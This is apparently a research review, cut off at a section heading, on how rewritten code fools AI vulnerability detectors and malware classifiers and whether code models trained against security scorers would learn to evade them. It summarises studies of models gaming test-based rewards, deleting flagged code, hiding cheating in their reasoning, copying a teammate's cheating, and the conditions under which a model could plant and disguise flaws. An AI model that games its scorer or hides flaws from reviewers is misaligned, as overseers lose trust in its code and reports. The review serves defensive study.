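In one example from the study, an agent missed a flaw even though it ran code to check for it. On the original version of ua-parser-js, a library that identifies browsers, Codex suspected that a very long header could make a text search extremely slow. It ran a test, saw the delay and reported the flaw. In the rewritten version, inserted code made the header look as if the program had already cleaned it. Codex misread the code and based its check on that misreading, so the result reinforced the mistake and Codex reported nothing.

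Tian and colleagues examined twelve flaws that Codex consistently found despite the rewrites. In eight cases, the important checks and operations were still readable enough for Codex to confirm the flaw by inspection or a short test. In the other four, the added code contained what Codex needed to decode the rewritten parts. In all twelve, the path from the attacker's input to the flaw was short.

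Warnings and code cleanup restored only part of Codex's lost recall. When the researchers told Codex that someone might have modified the code to hinder analysis, its recall rose from 30.0% to 37.5%. When they also described the kinds of rewrite and removed all comments and dead code, it rose to 42.5%, still below the original 62.5%.

How much more damage rewrites designed for agents do than a conventional obfuscator depends on the agent. Codex lost 20% of its detections to the obfuscator and 52% to the new rules. Claude Code lost 47.5% to the obfuscator, nearly as much as the 55% it lost to the rules, although some of the loss to the obfuscator may come from flaws that the obfuscator broke.

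These losses are larger than the 44% of correct verdicts that GPT-5-mini lost in Sun and colleagues' attack on LLM detectors, but smaller than the 87% or more that the other five models lost. The rewrites, programs and model generations differ too much for this comparison to show whether agents resist better. None of these studies tested that directly by giving the same model the same rewritten code with and without permission to run it.

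### From hiding flaws to scoring code

Like Zhu and colleagues, Tian and colleagues want to protect software from attackers' agents, but they acknowledge that their rewrites could also hide flaws from legitimate reviewers. They plan to release their tool only to applicants whose intended use they have reviewed. Their results show that some of the best agents of late 2026 can miss a flaw they would otherwise find after a rewrite that doesn't change how the program behaves. That finding applies directly to an agent that scores a code model's output, though the drop in detection may be a different size.

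The samples are small. With 40 applications, each flaw counts for 2.5 percentage points of recall, and Zhu and colleagues used even fewer programs in their experiments. The flaws also come from public records of mistakes in established projects. A code model may make different mistakes, and one that deliberately hides a flaw could select which flaw to write.

A scorer also usually has an easier search than the agents in these studies, because a release gate reviews a particular change and the agents had to look through a whole project. OpenAI's agent, for example, starts from each new change. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that a narrower search would help. Most of the edits they tested did less damage when confined to the functions involved in the crash than when allowed anywhere in the repository, so some of the harm probably came from misdirecting the search. Repair agents, which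 start from a bug report, lost at most 6.7 points in Mahmud and colleagues' experiments, although those rewrites were also milder. But a reviewer who knows where to start may still have to connect code in different files, which the agent failed to do in Mongoose.

Decoys could backfire in a review, because a gate that blocks any suspicious change would block one full of code that looks vulnerable. They would help a dishonest author mainly against a gate that blocks only confirmed flaws, because the agent could run out of budget before confirming the real flaw.

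Access to the original code may matter most. Tian and colleagues assume that the attacker has no copy from before the rewrite, and Zhu and colleagues reset the files' modification dates so that agents could not see which ones had changed. A company reviewing a change to its own software has the previous version, so its agent can compare the two, investigate why a supposedly small fix rearranges twenty files, and run both versions on the same inputs. This advantage disappears when a model writes a program from scratch, as in many training tasks, because there is no plainer version to compare with and the flaw may have been disguised from the start.

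Cost also limits the use of agents in training. In the JavaScript study, running Claude Code cost an average of $0.86 and took two and a half minutes for each original application, compared with about $2 and five minutes for each rewritten one. At those prices, scoring 1,000 attempts per training step would cost between $860 and $2,000. Short programs would cost less, but a developer scoring thousands of attempts per step has a strong reason to use a cheaper detector that only reads the code.

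## Do malware detectors fail in the same way?

Malware detectors can also lose most of their recall when code is rewritten, but many are more accurate to begin with. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, built a detector that caught 95.3% of malicious Python packages while flagging 1% of harmless ones. By comparison, GPT-5-mini flagged more than half of the harmless functions in the tests by Sun and colleagues. When Montaruli and colleagues searched automatically for rewrites that lowered their detector's score, its recall fell to 24.3%. GuardDog, a tool that uses fixed rules, caught 6.6% of the malicious packages at the same 1% false positive rate before the rewrites and 1.0% after them.

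### What a malware author can change

A malware author expects a detector to check the program and can keep changing it until it passes. The author also has few limits on the size of the changes. In research on image classifiers, an altered picture usually has to look the same to a person, so the changes must be small. But people who install a phone app don't see its code, so its author can add thousands of irrelevant lines. The author can even break parts of the program, as long as it still does the intended harm.

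But many malware detectors first turn each program into a list of numbers, called features, instead of reading its code as text. The features record facts such as whether an Android app asks for permission to send text messages. A researcher can easily change a number in the list, but the new list may not correspond to any working program. Suppose a malicious app sends expensive text messages, and a detector would clear it if the permission feature were 0 instead of 1. To make that change in the real app, its author would have to remove the permission, and the app could no longer send the messages.

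Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, describe this difficulty formally. Let *φ* be the procedure that turns a program *z* into its features *x*. A test on features alone looks for a change *δ* that makes the detector clear *x* + *δ*. A real author has to apply a rewrite *T* to the program itself, which gives

*φ*(*T*(*z*)) = *x* + *δ* + *η*

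where *η* stands for side effects, the other features that change because the program has to keep working. Adding a call to a calendar function, for example, may also require an import and suitable arguments, and the detector may record those too. Side effects can make a program look more malicious or less, and the author usually can't calculate them in advance.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a rewrite can fool a detector only if some permitted change to the features would also fool it. So a detector that withstands every permitted change is safe from rewrites too. A detector can also be safe from rewrites without withstanding every such change, because there may be no working program with the features that fool it. Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, found that this difference matters in practice. They retrained Android detectors that are now outdated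 on altered features, which gave little or no protection against actual modified apps. The gap between these detectors and others retrained on modified apps reached 96%.

### Four conditions for a realistic test

Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs an attack of this kind to specify four conditions in advance.

| Condition | What the tester has to specify | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
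| Available changes | The changes an author could make automatically | Altering a feature with no matching change to the program |
| Preserved behaviour | The tests that show the program still does its harm | Removing a permission that the malware needs |
| Plausibility | How the program would look to a person who inspects it | Replacing every name with random characters |
| Survival of preprocessing | The automatic clean-up that the change has to survive | Relying on a comment when the detector's owner strips comments |

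They define preserved behaviour by a set of tests. They count a rewrite as surviving preprocessing only if each expected clean-up step leaves the rewritten program exactly as it was. This is stricter than a malware author needs, because if clean-up removes one of ten changes, the other nine may still fool the detector. In an extended version of the paper, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replace this condition with "absent artifacts", which emphasises whether the rewrite leaves telltale traces.

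The same conditions apply to tests of vulnerability detectors. Sun and colleagues added text to comments and unused branches. This text preserves behaviour but is often implausible, and an owner could remove much of it by stripping comments and dead code.

Pierazzi and colleagues showed that an attack can meet all four conditions by inserting working pieces of harmless Android apps into malicious ones. Using a collection of 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018, they evaded both DREBIN, then a leading detector, and a version hardened against such attacks. Modifying each app took a few minutes on average. Both detectors are now outdated, but researchers still use the same general approach.

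### Rewriting malware with language models

Language models can produce rewrites that look more natural than the output of older tools. *Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, published in December 2024 by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a test of the company's own classifier for malicious JavaScript. A language model rewrote a few hundred scripts, guided by the classifier's score, and the classifier changed its verdict from malicious to harmless for 88% of them. The company has since retrained the classifier on rewritten scripts.

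The team checked behaviour with a tool that simulates many possible paths through a script, and discarded any rewrite that changed the script's actions or network activity. Broken scripts therefore probably account for few of the successes. The evidence about other companies' detectors is weaker. In one example, 13 products on VirusTotal, a service that runs a file through many security products, flagged the original script, but none flagged the rewritten one, even four days later. A single example can't show how often a rewrite that evades one detector also evades others.

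*LLMalMorph* (Akil, Li and colleagues, July 2025) shows how much the results can depend on whether the malware still works. The study used a language model to produce 618 variants of ten Windows malware programs, without searching for changes that fooled any particular detector. A person fixed the variants that didn't compile. On VirusTotal, 449 of the variants triggered fewer products than their originals did. The average share of products that flagged the malware fell by 31 percentage points for the simplest program and by 10 to 15 points for three others. Many products still flagged the variants of these programs, so a lower detection rate did not mean that a variant had escaped detection.

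The researchers then ran the less-detected variants in a sandbox and recorded their API calls (requests to the operating system or other software, such as to open a file). A variant passed if it reproduced at least 96% of the original's calls in the same order, with extra calls allowed. Between 20% and 86% of these variants passed, depending on the program, and fewer than half passed for five of the ten programs. Many of the less-detected variants may therefore no longer have worked as malware.

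The study's highest success rate, 91%, needs the same caution. Akil and colleagues tested three machine-learning classifiers, each set to a false positive rate of 0.1%. Two flagged none of the ten original programs, and the third flagged only four. The 91% comes from one type of rewrite applied to one of those four. Of the 24 combinations of program and rewrite type, 15 never fooled the classifier, and the average success rate across all 24 was about 20%. The success rate also counts variants that no longer worked. For the program with the 91% result, only 30% of the variants that did better on VirusTotal kept their behaviour.

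Newer work also finds large losses in accuracy, but with a weaker check that the rewritten code behaves the same. *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring* (Tran, Dahle and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that use a map of which functions in an app call which others, and a numerical summary of each function's code. One such classifier was about 95% accurate on ordinary test samples. After a small language model rewrote the functions, its accuracy was 48% on 100 samples from its training data and 34% on 100 samples it had never seen.

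These classifiers sort malware into families, so a wrong answer does not mean that the sample was labelled harmless. Tran and colleagues also never turned the rewritten code back into working apps, so the language model may have changed what some functions did. Even without rewriting, the classifier was only 58% accurate on malware chosen to differ from its training data, and rewriting lowered its accuracy further.

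General-purpose language models have similar trouble when they act as malware detectors. *Digital Camouflage* (Böke, 2025) found that obfuscation applied by a compiler easily misled ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Flash 2.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer models have since replaced all three.

### Detectors that watch a program run

A detector can avoid many of these problems by running the program and monitoring its behavior, which does not change when a variable is renamed. Such a detector typically uses a sandbox, records the sequence of API calls, and classifies the sequence with a neural network. But that sequence is the network's only input, and a malware author can change it without changing the harm, for example by adding calls that have no lasting effect.

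*Tarallo* (Digregorio, Maccarrone and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two neural detectors, using Windows malware from a public collection. The team modified the malware itself and reran it, whereas some earlier researchers had only edited the recorded call sequences. Rerunning matters because a program can behave differently from one run to the next, so a change that hides one run may not hide another. The team ran each program five times before and five times after the change. Any call that appeared in every original run also had to appear after the change.

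By this measure, 89% of the modified programs kept their behaviour. Digregorio and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, since some of the differences in the other 11% may be ordinary variation between runs.

With full access to one detector, the attack succeeded in up to 99% of runs, but that figure comes from the narrowest setting, which covered only 73 runs of programs to which the attack could add very few kinds of call. In the broadest setting, the two versions of the attack succeeded in 57% and 65% of runs. Against the other detector, which the attack was not designed for, they succeeded in 47% to 63%.

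At its recommended setting, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector in that last test didn't reliably detect the original malware, so the team relaxed the setting until it flagged between 10% and 33% of harmless programs. The test therefore can't show how well the attack would work on a detector that is both accurate and usable, but it does show that monitoring a program as it runs isn't enough to make a detector robust.

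Behaviour-based detectors can also fail without an attacker. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) compares records of how the same programs behaved in sandboxes and on real computers. Two records from the same sandbox were almost always very similar, but records from two real computers were not. Sandbox records differed much more from real ones than from those of other sandboxes. A detector trained on sandbox records therefore has to classify unfamiliar records as soon as it runs on ordinary computers.

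Unlike the crashes that detection agents look for, a list of API calls is only circumstantial evidence, because harmless programs also open files and contact servers.

### Learning to evade from verdicts alone

The largest of these studies, *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, August 2026), used reinforcement learning to train a program to disguise Android malware. At each step, the program either adds a piece of code from a harmless app or submits the result to the detector, which returns only a verdict of "malicious" or "harmless". The program learns a policy, a general rule for choosing the next step, which it can then apply to malware it was not trained on.

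McFadden and colleagues trained the program against one detector and then tested it on another, which had been trained on different apps. They used seven detector designs, from DREBIN to recent neural networks, and three sets of features, and trained the detectors on apps from 2021 or 2022. Across all 1,764 combinations of training detector and target detector, the program evaded the target 78.8% of the time within 20 submissions.

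An attack that randomly chose which changes to make and when to submit succeeded 59.4% of the time with the same pieces of code. Learning therefore added about 19 percentage points, and most of the success came because the detectors were easily misled by added harmless code. Three earlier Android attacks, given the same pieces and the same limited access, succeeded 57% to 65% of the time.

McFadden and colleagues also compared the policy with the simpler approach of disguising an app until it fools the practice detector, then sending that same app to the target.

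| Difference between practice detector and target | Success of the policy | Success of the finished app |
|---|---|---|
| Training apps only | 96.6% | 59.4% |
| Design of the detector | 87.4% | 44.7% |
| Features the detector uses | 78.8% | 42.5% |
| Design, features and training period | 73.0% | 41.3% |
| All combinations | 78.8% | 43.3% |

The policy has an advantage in this comparison because it can keep changing the app after each failure, while a finished app gets one attempt. Still, on average it overtook the finished apps within three submissions. The difference was largest for DRMD, a detector also trained by reinforcement learning. When the practice detector differed in every respect, the policy fooled DRMD 41.1% of the time, compared with 4.2% for finished apps. A company that keeps its detector private and uses an unusual design would therefore gain some protection, but less than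 a test with finished apps suggests.

The study preserves behaviour by design, since it only adds code and leaves the malicious part alone. McFadden and colleagues calculated how each addition would change the features but did not build and run the finished apps. They treated the additions as plausible because the code came from real apps, but a person inspecting a modified app might still question unrelated code, such as part of a shopping app in a torch app.

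The success rate also rises as the detector ages. It was 70.0% on malware from the same year as the training data, about 79% on malware from a year later, 89.4% after two years and 95.4% after three. All these tests used only malware that every detector caught before the additions. McFadden and colleagues report a misclassification rate of 63.8% for undisguised malware from 2022, so an attacker often would not have needed the policy.

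### Shared causes and different ones

Malware detectors that use language models and classifiers trained on features both rely partly on the names in code. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026) describes a test of both kinds on Python packages after an obfuscator had replaced the names with random strings. SocketAI, which uses a language model, lost 6.2 points of accuracy, which the paper attributes to the loss of informative names. The feature-based classifiers lost between 7 and 23 points, partly because they measured how random the names looked and their training data contained no such values. IntelGuard, the paper's own tool, has a language model describe what the code does before judging it, and lost only 2.5 points.

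In the same test, another tool, Bandit4Mal, began to flag far more packages, both malicious and benign. Its accuracy rose by 26 points, but its false positive rate also rose, from 11% to 55%. Some language models responded similarly to obfuscated vulnerable code, raising more alarms without identifying more flaws.

Another shared cause is that many detectors weigh signs of danger against signs of harmlessness. Malware authors can't easily remove the signs of danger, because the program needs the code that produces them, but they can add as many harmless-looking parts as they like. REPLICANT relies entirely on such additions, and the text that Sun and colleagues placed in comments and unused branches has a similar effect on LLM detectors. A monotone detector, in which additions can never lower the score, would not have this weakness.

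Malware detection and vulnerability detection differ in how much evidence the code contains. Malware must contain code that does something harmful, such as reading stored passwords and sending them away. A vulnerability is often the absence of code, such as a missing check on the length of a message. This difference helps explain why many vulnerability detectors can barely tell flawed code from its repaired version even before a rewrite, while malware detectors do well on familiar samples but fail on disguised ones.

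Malware detectors also get worse as malware changes, even if nobody targets them. When Montaruli and colleagues ran their detector on 122,398 new releases from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, it caught 68% of the malicious ones, compared with 95% on the benchmark. Malicious releases were so rare that a false positive rate of 1% produced five false alarms for every true one.

Few of the malicious packages in that collection seemed to be heavily disguised. Montaruli and colleagues' two detectors, one of them retrained on rewritten packages, together found 254 malicious packages, and only 66 (26%) used any kind of obfuscation covered by the study. The true share could be higher, because both detectors missed another 100 malicious packages, some of which may have escaped detection because they were disguised. Still, many attackers apparently made little effort to hide their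 code, perhaps because PyPI had ended its own trial of automatic malware scanning about two years earlier over false alarms.

A deliberately planted vulnerability is hard to detect because, as with malware, its author is trying to evade the scorer, and because, as with an accidental vulnerability, an ordinary sandbox run would reveal nothing without the input that triggers the flaw. If colleagues will review the change, though, it has to look plausible, which limits its author much more than a malware author who distributes a finished app. Thousands of lines borrowed from an unrelated program would be easy to notice in a pull request.

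## Would a code model learn to evade its security scorer, by accident or on purpose?

In most experiments so far, a person or a search program chose the rewrites. A code model could also learn to write code that its security scorer wrongly clears. Training that uses the scorer's verdict as a proxy for real security might reward such code by accident. Developers might reward evasion explicitly, as McFadden and colleagues did when they trained their program to disguise Android malware. A capable model might also set out to evade a scorer without being trained to. Published work covers accidental rewards most and a model's own deliberate evasion least.

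### A security reward, term by term

Wu and colleagues call their training method SecCoderX. They wrote about 24,000 programming tasks, each meant to tempt a model into one particular kind of weakness. The model attempts a task, and the detector receives the code along with the name of that weakness and gives a verdict. The reward for the attempt is

*f* + *v* + *l* + *v* × *l* × (1 + *s*)

The format term *f* is 1 if the model puts its code in a marked block. The security term *v* is 2 if the detector clears the code and 0 if it flags it. The length term *l* compares the program's line count with that of a reference, the program the model wrote for the same task before training. It is 1 if the new program is between 30% shorter and 50% longer, −0.5 if it is 30% to 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. The similarity term *s* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the program's structure matches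 the reference, ignoring names. For correctly formatted code, the totals are as follows.

| Length compared with the reference | Reward if the detector clears the code | Reward if the detector flags it |
|---|---|---|
| From 30% shorter to 50% longer | 6 to 8 | 2 |
| 30% to 50% shorter | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Shorter or longer than that | −7 to −3 | −1 |

An empty file always counts as safe, but the length term lowers its reward to about −3. A full-length program with an obvious flaw earns 2, so the model gets more reward by leaving the flaw in than by deleting the program.

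The same rule can penalize real fixes. If the reference is a four-line function and a fix adds three lines of checks, the new version is 75% longer, so it gets −3 at most, even though the flawed original would have gotten 2.

This reward doesn't involve running the code. Wu and colleagues considered it too expensive to write good tests for so many tasks, so they used length and structure as a proxy for whether the code works. A disguised flaw could satisfy both measures. A flawed program that differs from the reference only in its names would earn the full 8 points if the detector cleared it. A real repair would usually earn slightly less because it changes the structure a little.

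How much this matters depends on how often the detector is wrong. Across four benchmarks, it caught 81.2% of the vulnerable samples on average, and 59.4% of its alarms were correct. If half of the samples were harmless, it wrongly flagged about 56% of them. Suppose it does equally well during training, and every attempt has an acceptable length and a similarity of 0.9. A secure program then scores about 4.6 points on average and a vulnerable one about 3.1. The reward favours security, but if a style of writing led the detector to clear flawed code more than 44% of the time, using that style would score higher than fixing the flaws.

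Wu and colleagues trained three small, now outdated models this way. For the largest, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of programs rated secure on two security benchmarks rose from 47.6% to 54.0%, while the functionality score fell from 57.3% to 56.3%. The benchmarks used their own checks instead of the reward detector, so at least part of what the model learned carried over to other scorers. But on one of the benchmarks, CodeLlama-7B's score for code that both works and is secure fell from 19.0% to 18.1%.

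Wu and colleagues also retrained the model with parts of the reward missing. Without the length term, the score for function rose by 0.8 points and the secure share fell by 5.7 points. The model did not produce empty programs, and the similarity term may have been enough to prevent them, since an empty file has no structure in common with the reference. Without the similarity term, the score for function fell by 5.6 points and the secure share rose by 2.0, so the model had traded some function for better verdicts.

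A reward based on a static analyser can fail in a simpler way, because the analyser finds nothing to report in broken code. *SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with a reward that combined tests with results from Bandit, an analyser for Python. It compared four versions of the model on 20 prompts each. Bandit raised no alerts, so every program earned the full security reward, even though only 15% of the programs from one version were valid Python. The study is a small pilot, but it shows another form of the empty-file problem.

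### Flaws that need no disguise

A model gains from disguising a flaw only if the scorer would otherwise flag it. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, measured how often static analysers flag insecure code. They had Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V4.1-flash write programs for 140 Python tasks from SecEvalPlus, a benchmark that tests function and security separately. Between 62.0% and 87.3% of the working programs failed at least one security test, depending on the model. The analysers Semgrep and Bandit flagged only 4.2% to 5.6% of these insecure programs.

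If the analysers' verdict had been the reward, about 95% of the insecure programs would have received the full reward without any changes. Training on that reward would teach a model little about security, but it would also put little pressure on the model to disguise insecure code.

The result depends heavily on the tasks, since many of the weaknesses in SecEvalPlus have no fixed pattern for a rule to match. Lunghi and colleagues also tested the analysers on RiskyPy, which includes only tasks on which an analyser had flagged a model's solution. The analysers caught 80.0% to 93.8% of the insecure programs there, but they flagged 75.5% to 89.6% of all working programs, so an alert was hardly any evidence of a flaw.

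Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, checked several scorers against their own reading of a small sample of programs written by a security-trained version of Mistral-7B. CodeQL found 2 of the 21 vulnerable programs, Bandit found 3, and a third analyser, Bearer, found 9. Llama 3.3 70B, used as a detector, flagged all 21 vulnerable programs but also all 21 harmless ones. As a reward, CodeQL would have given full marks to nearly every program and Llama to none, so neither would have shown which programs needed changing.

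Newer coding agents still write a lot of insecure code. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark of 105 C and C++ tasks based on real vulnerabilities. Even the best pairing of agent and model wrote code that was both correct and secure only 23.8% of the time.

### Deleting the function along with the flaw

When a scorer raises alerts, the best-documented shortcut is to remove the code that triggers them. Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026) audited three methods for making language models write safer code in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*. One of them, PromSec, has a model rewrite a program repeatedly until an analyser reports nothing or the attempts run out. CodeQL rated 98.5% of PromSec's programs secure, but 60.0% did not work when run, and only 13.3% passed the tests for both function and security.

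The headline figure is 15.5%, for programs that passed the tests and were also cleared by two analysers and GPT-4o. Adding conditions cannot raise a pass rate, so the 15.5% and the 13.3% cannot both be right as defined. CodeQL's figure is more than six times too high by either figure.

The other two methods, SVEN and SafeCoder, train a model on secure and insecure examples. CodeQL rated about 65% of their programs secure, but only 3% to 6% passed the tests. In a further experiment, Tessa and colleagues reversed the security advice in each task's comments, for instance by asking the model to disable a check. The share of PromSec's programs that CodeQL rated secure rose to 99.4%, but the share that didn't work also rose, to 70.8%.

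The audit used outdated base models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and CodeLlama-7B, which probably explains some of the broken code. When Lunghi and colleagues ran their own version of PromSec on SecEvalPlus, the share of working programs fell from 72.9% to 37.1% with Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, but only from 82.6% to 81.0% with the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-flash.

Dai and colleagues applied four methods, including the three in the later audit, to DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. They then examined the 183 cases in which an insecure but working program had become one that the analysers cleared but that no longer worked. In about 78% of these cases, the method had simply removed the vulnerable code. One program that should have created a list of files kept only its imports and the first line of its function. In a few cases the output was gibberish, such as one word repeated over and over.

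In eight of the 183 cases, the program still contained a vulnerability that the analysers had missed. But Dai and colleagues inspected only programs that had stopped working. A program that still worked and contained a well-hidden flaw would have counted as a success for the method, so their study could not have found this kind of disguise, which matters most.

Even a security test that attacks the running program can reward code that no longer works, because attacks fail on a server they cannot reach. Lunghi and colleagues also tested server applications by attacking them. The tasks required the server to accept connections from other machines, which Semgrep flags. When the researchers passed this alert to the models, the models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, although their instructions gave the task priority. For DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the share of applications that the attacks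 broke into fell from 32.1% to 22.2%, but the share that worked also fell, from 65.9% to 48.0%.

### Cleared but still insecure

To find disguised flaws, a tester has to look for working programs that the scorer clears but that are still insecure. Lunghi and colleagues counted such programs in an experiment where Semgrep checked a model's code as the model wrote it. Each time Semgrep raised an alert, their software deleted the code from the flagged line onwards and told the model which rule it had broken. They then compared the result with what the model had written without alerts.

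| Model | Alert gone, program working and secure | Alert gone, program working but insecure |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | 64 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 15 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 1 | 9 |

These counts come from 780 cases across three benchmarks. In most of the other cases, the alert remained, the program had been secure to begin with, or the program didn't work. When the two Qwen models cleared an alert and kept the program working, they more often left it insecure than made it secure.

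Lunghi and colleagues call the cases in the last column "silenced", but they point out that the model may have fixed the flaw behind the alert and left a different one, without hiding anything. The labels are also uncertain. Most of the cases arose on RiskyPy, where a language model judged the code's security. Its labels matched those of each of two human experts on 72% to 74% of a sample, and the experts agreed with each other on only 66%.

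The same experiment shows that grading a model with the scorer that guided it is misleading. On RiskyPy, the alerts raised the share of DeepSeek's programs that worked and triggered no analyser from 10.0% to 57.1%, but the share that worked and that the judge considered secure rose only from 52.5% to 64.4%.

This experiment involved no training, so none of the models could have learned a lasting habit. No public experiment appears to show a code model learning to disguise vulnerabilities from a security scorer without being set up to do so, and this one seems to come closest. In the nearest parallel from training, *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) penalised a model for cheating on programming tasks, using a detector that checked only the words in its code. The model kept cheating in a form the detector mostly missed, although the prompts had encouraged it to cheat in the first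 place.

*Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) describes a model that wrote insecure code and, instead of disguising the flaw, added a comment warning that the code was highly insecure.

The lack of examples is weak evidence that disguise won't happen. Few researchers have trained code models against security scorers, and the models used by Wu and colleagues and by Sijwali and Saha were small. Many evaluations of such training also rely on static analysers, so they count a flaw that the analyser misses as a success.

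There are reasons to expect that stronger training would teach a model to disguise flaws. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that a model already shows occasionally, and undeserved rewards would not be rare. Even random new names flipped some of the LLM detectors' correct verdicts in Sun and colleagues' tests, so a model that varies its style between attempts would sometimes earn the security reward for a flawed program. For this to become a habit, the same choices would have to work on many tasks. Sun and colleagues' optimised text worked on thousands of functions, but they found it by search, and ordinary variation in a model's style might never come close to it. A model may also learn to delete code before it learns to disguise flaws, because an empty function satisfies almost any scorer and takes no skill to write.

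### Shortcuts in rewards based on tests

Developers who train models to write code usually reward them for passing tests, and there is much more evidence about how models game this reward. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked models for patches that pass a task's tests without solving the problem, then ran each patch that passed and compared its behaviour with the official fix's. Claude Sonnet 4 found a patch that passed but behaved differently on 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on 57.8%, averaged over three runs.

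Many of the differences were minor. On 21.8% of the tasks, Sonnet 5.5's patch gave a different result on an input that the problem description mentions. Comparing behaviour was necessary because Sonnet 5.5 reproduced the official fix in 31% of its supposed exploits when it was not shown part of that fix.

Rajan also ran 873 patches that developers had already used to train an open coding model because the patches had passed their tests. In his main review, 60 of them (6.9%) were wrong fixes. One dropped two security checks from a login service, including the requirement for an encrypted connection. In a second training set, one wrong fix sent a cookie to every subdomain of a website, which the setting was meant to prevent. Both fixes had passed their tests. Language models made all of these judgements. In two of the reviews of the first set, 6.4% of the patches were judged wrong in both and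 10.5% in at least one.

A program can also pass every test honestly and still be unsafe. *When Talk Isn't Code* (2026) describes three programs that Kimi 2.6 wrote to reassemble network messages that arrive in pieces. All three passed all the public tests, but of the 25 attacks on them that gave a conclusive result, 22 succeeded. The tests checked that the programs reassembled valid messages but didn't check that they rejected malicious ones.

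Labs also report shortcuts from their own training runs. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models reused existing solutions they found in the project's history or in leftover copies of the code. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that models fetched published fixes, and that each round of closing such routes exposed more. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes training in which another model reads every submission that passes the tests, and submissions it judges to be hacks earn no reward.

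None of these shortcuts disguises a vulnerability, but they suggest that a model in training learns whichever way of earning reward is easiest to find, and that blocking one way leads it to others. A security scorer that is hard to satisfy by deleting code would make disguise a relatively easier way to earn reward. So would a judge like Beam's if it responds to how the code looks, because shortcuts that happen to look innocent would still be rewarded.

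### When evasion is the goal

In a 2025 demonstration reported by Windows Central, a researcher at the security company Outflank spent about three months and $1,500 to $1,600 training an open Qwen 2.5 model to produce malware that evades Microsoft Defender for Endpoint. The model succeeded about 8% of the time. Small groups could probably afford such training, but this model was trained to evade detection, so the result doesn't show whether a model rewarded for secure code would learn to evade its scorer.

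To evade a scorer on purpose without special training, a model would need skill at rewriting code, either knowledge of the scorer or access to its verdicts, and a motive. It would also need a setting where nobody checks the program's behaviour for the flaw.

Current models probably have much of the skill needed to evade a security scorer. Zhu and colleagues' coding agent misled frontier detection agents with ordinary edits, without knowing where the vulnerabilities were. A model that had planted the flaw itself would know where it was and could build the program around it. But it would also have to keep the flaw exploitable and the program working, and language models often break code when they rewrite it freely. The most direct evidence would be a measurement of how well a frontier model plants a working vulnerability and hides it from a named scorer, but nobody seems to have published one.

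The model would need little information about the scorer to evade it. Rewrites that Sun and colleagues optimised on an open model also worked against closed ones, and McFadden and colleagues' program learned from verdicts alone. Coding agents often receive more than that. GitHub, for example, gives them CodeQL alerts so that they can fix flaws. A dishonest agent could use the same feedback to check whether a disguise had worked.

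Motive is the condition with the least evidence. It could come from a user who asks for a hidden flaw, from habits learned in training, or from some aim of the model's own. Published experiments provide the most evidence about training. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on programming contest problems. The models could earn the reward by making the testing software report a pass for a wrong answer. They had earlier been given artificial documents about how that software works, but the training prompt did not mention cheating.

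All four models learned to cheat. Hu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 read the reasoning that the models wrote alongside their code. It judged that about 30% of the reasoning in the two Qwen models' cheating submissions left out the cheating or presented it as legitimate. The share was close to 100% for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The reward did not require concealment. Most of the concealment was omission, which a small model might do without intending to deceive. A simple program could still find the cheating in the code.

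In another test with different prompts, Hu and colleagues told the models not to cheat. This delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it. A model can therefore learn from its reward to act against its instructions, so using a security scorer's output as the reward creates enough incentive for a model to evade the scorer.

Hu and colleagues also measured how readily other models copy such behaviour. They gave each model ten submissions from one of the cheating models, presented as a teammate's work. Claude Opus 4.7 then cheated in 84.9% of its own submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, compared with 17.4% for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. Capable models therefore differ greatly, either in their tendency to use the trick or in whether they recognise it, so skill alone is a poor guide to the risk. Imitating a teammate's code is also very different from planning to hide a vulnerability.

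The last condition, the lack of a check on behaviour, is common. Wu and colleagues compute their reward without running the program, and a release gate that relies on an LLM detector doesn't run it either. Ordinary functional tests would not help much, since a planted vulnerability can leave everything the tests cover working. Only an input that triggers the flaw reveals it regardless of how the code looks, and someone has to find that input first.

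A model trying to evade its scorer might not need to disguise its insecure code. Static analysers missed about 95% of the insecure programs on SecEvalPlus, even though the models that wrote them were not trying to hide the flaws. A dishonest model could plant a kind of flaw that its scorer usually misses. The flaw would look like an honest mistake, and a rewriting test would not expose it, because such a test starts from flaws that the scorer has already caught.

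## Does cleaning the code or retraining the detector close the gap?

A company whose detector fails on rewritten code can clean the code before the detector reads it, or retrain the detector on rewritten samples. In published tests, both methods work well against rewrites the defender has prepared for and much less well against others.

### Stripping comments and preprocessor lines

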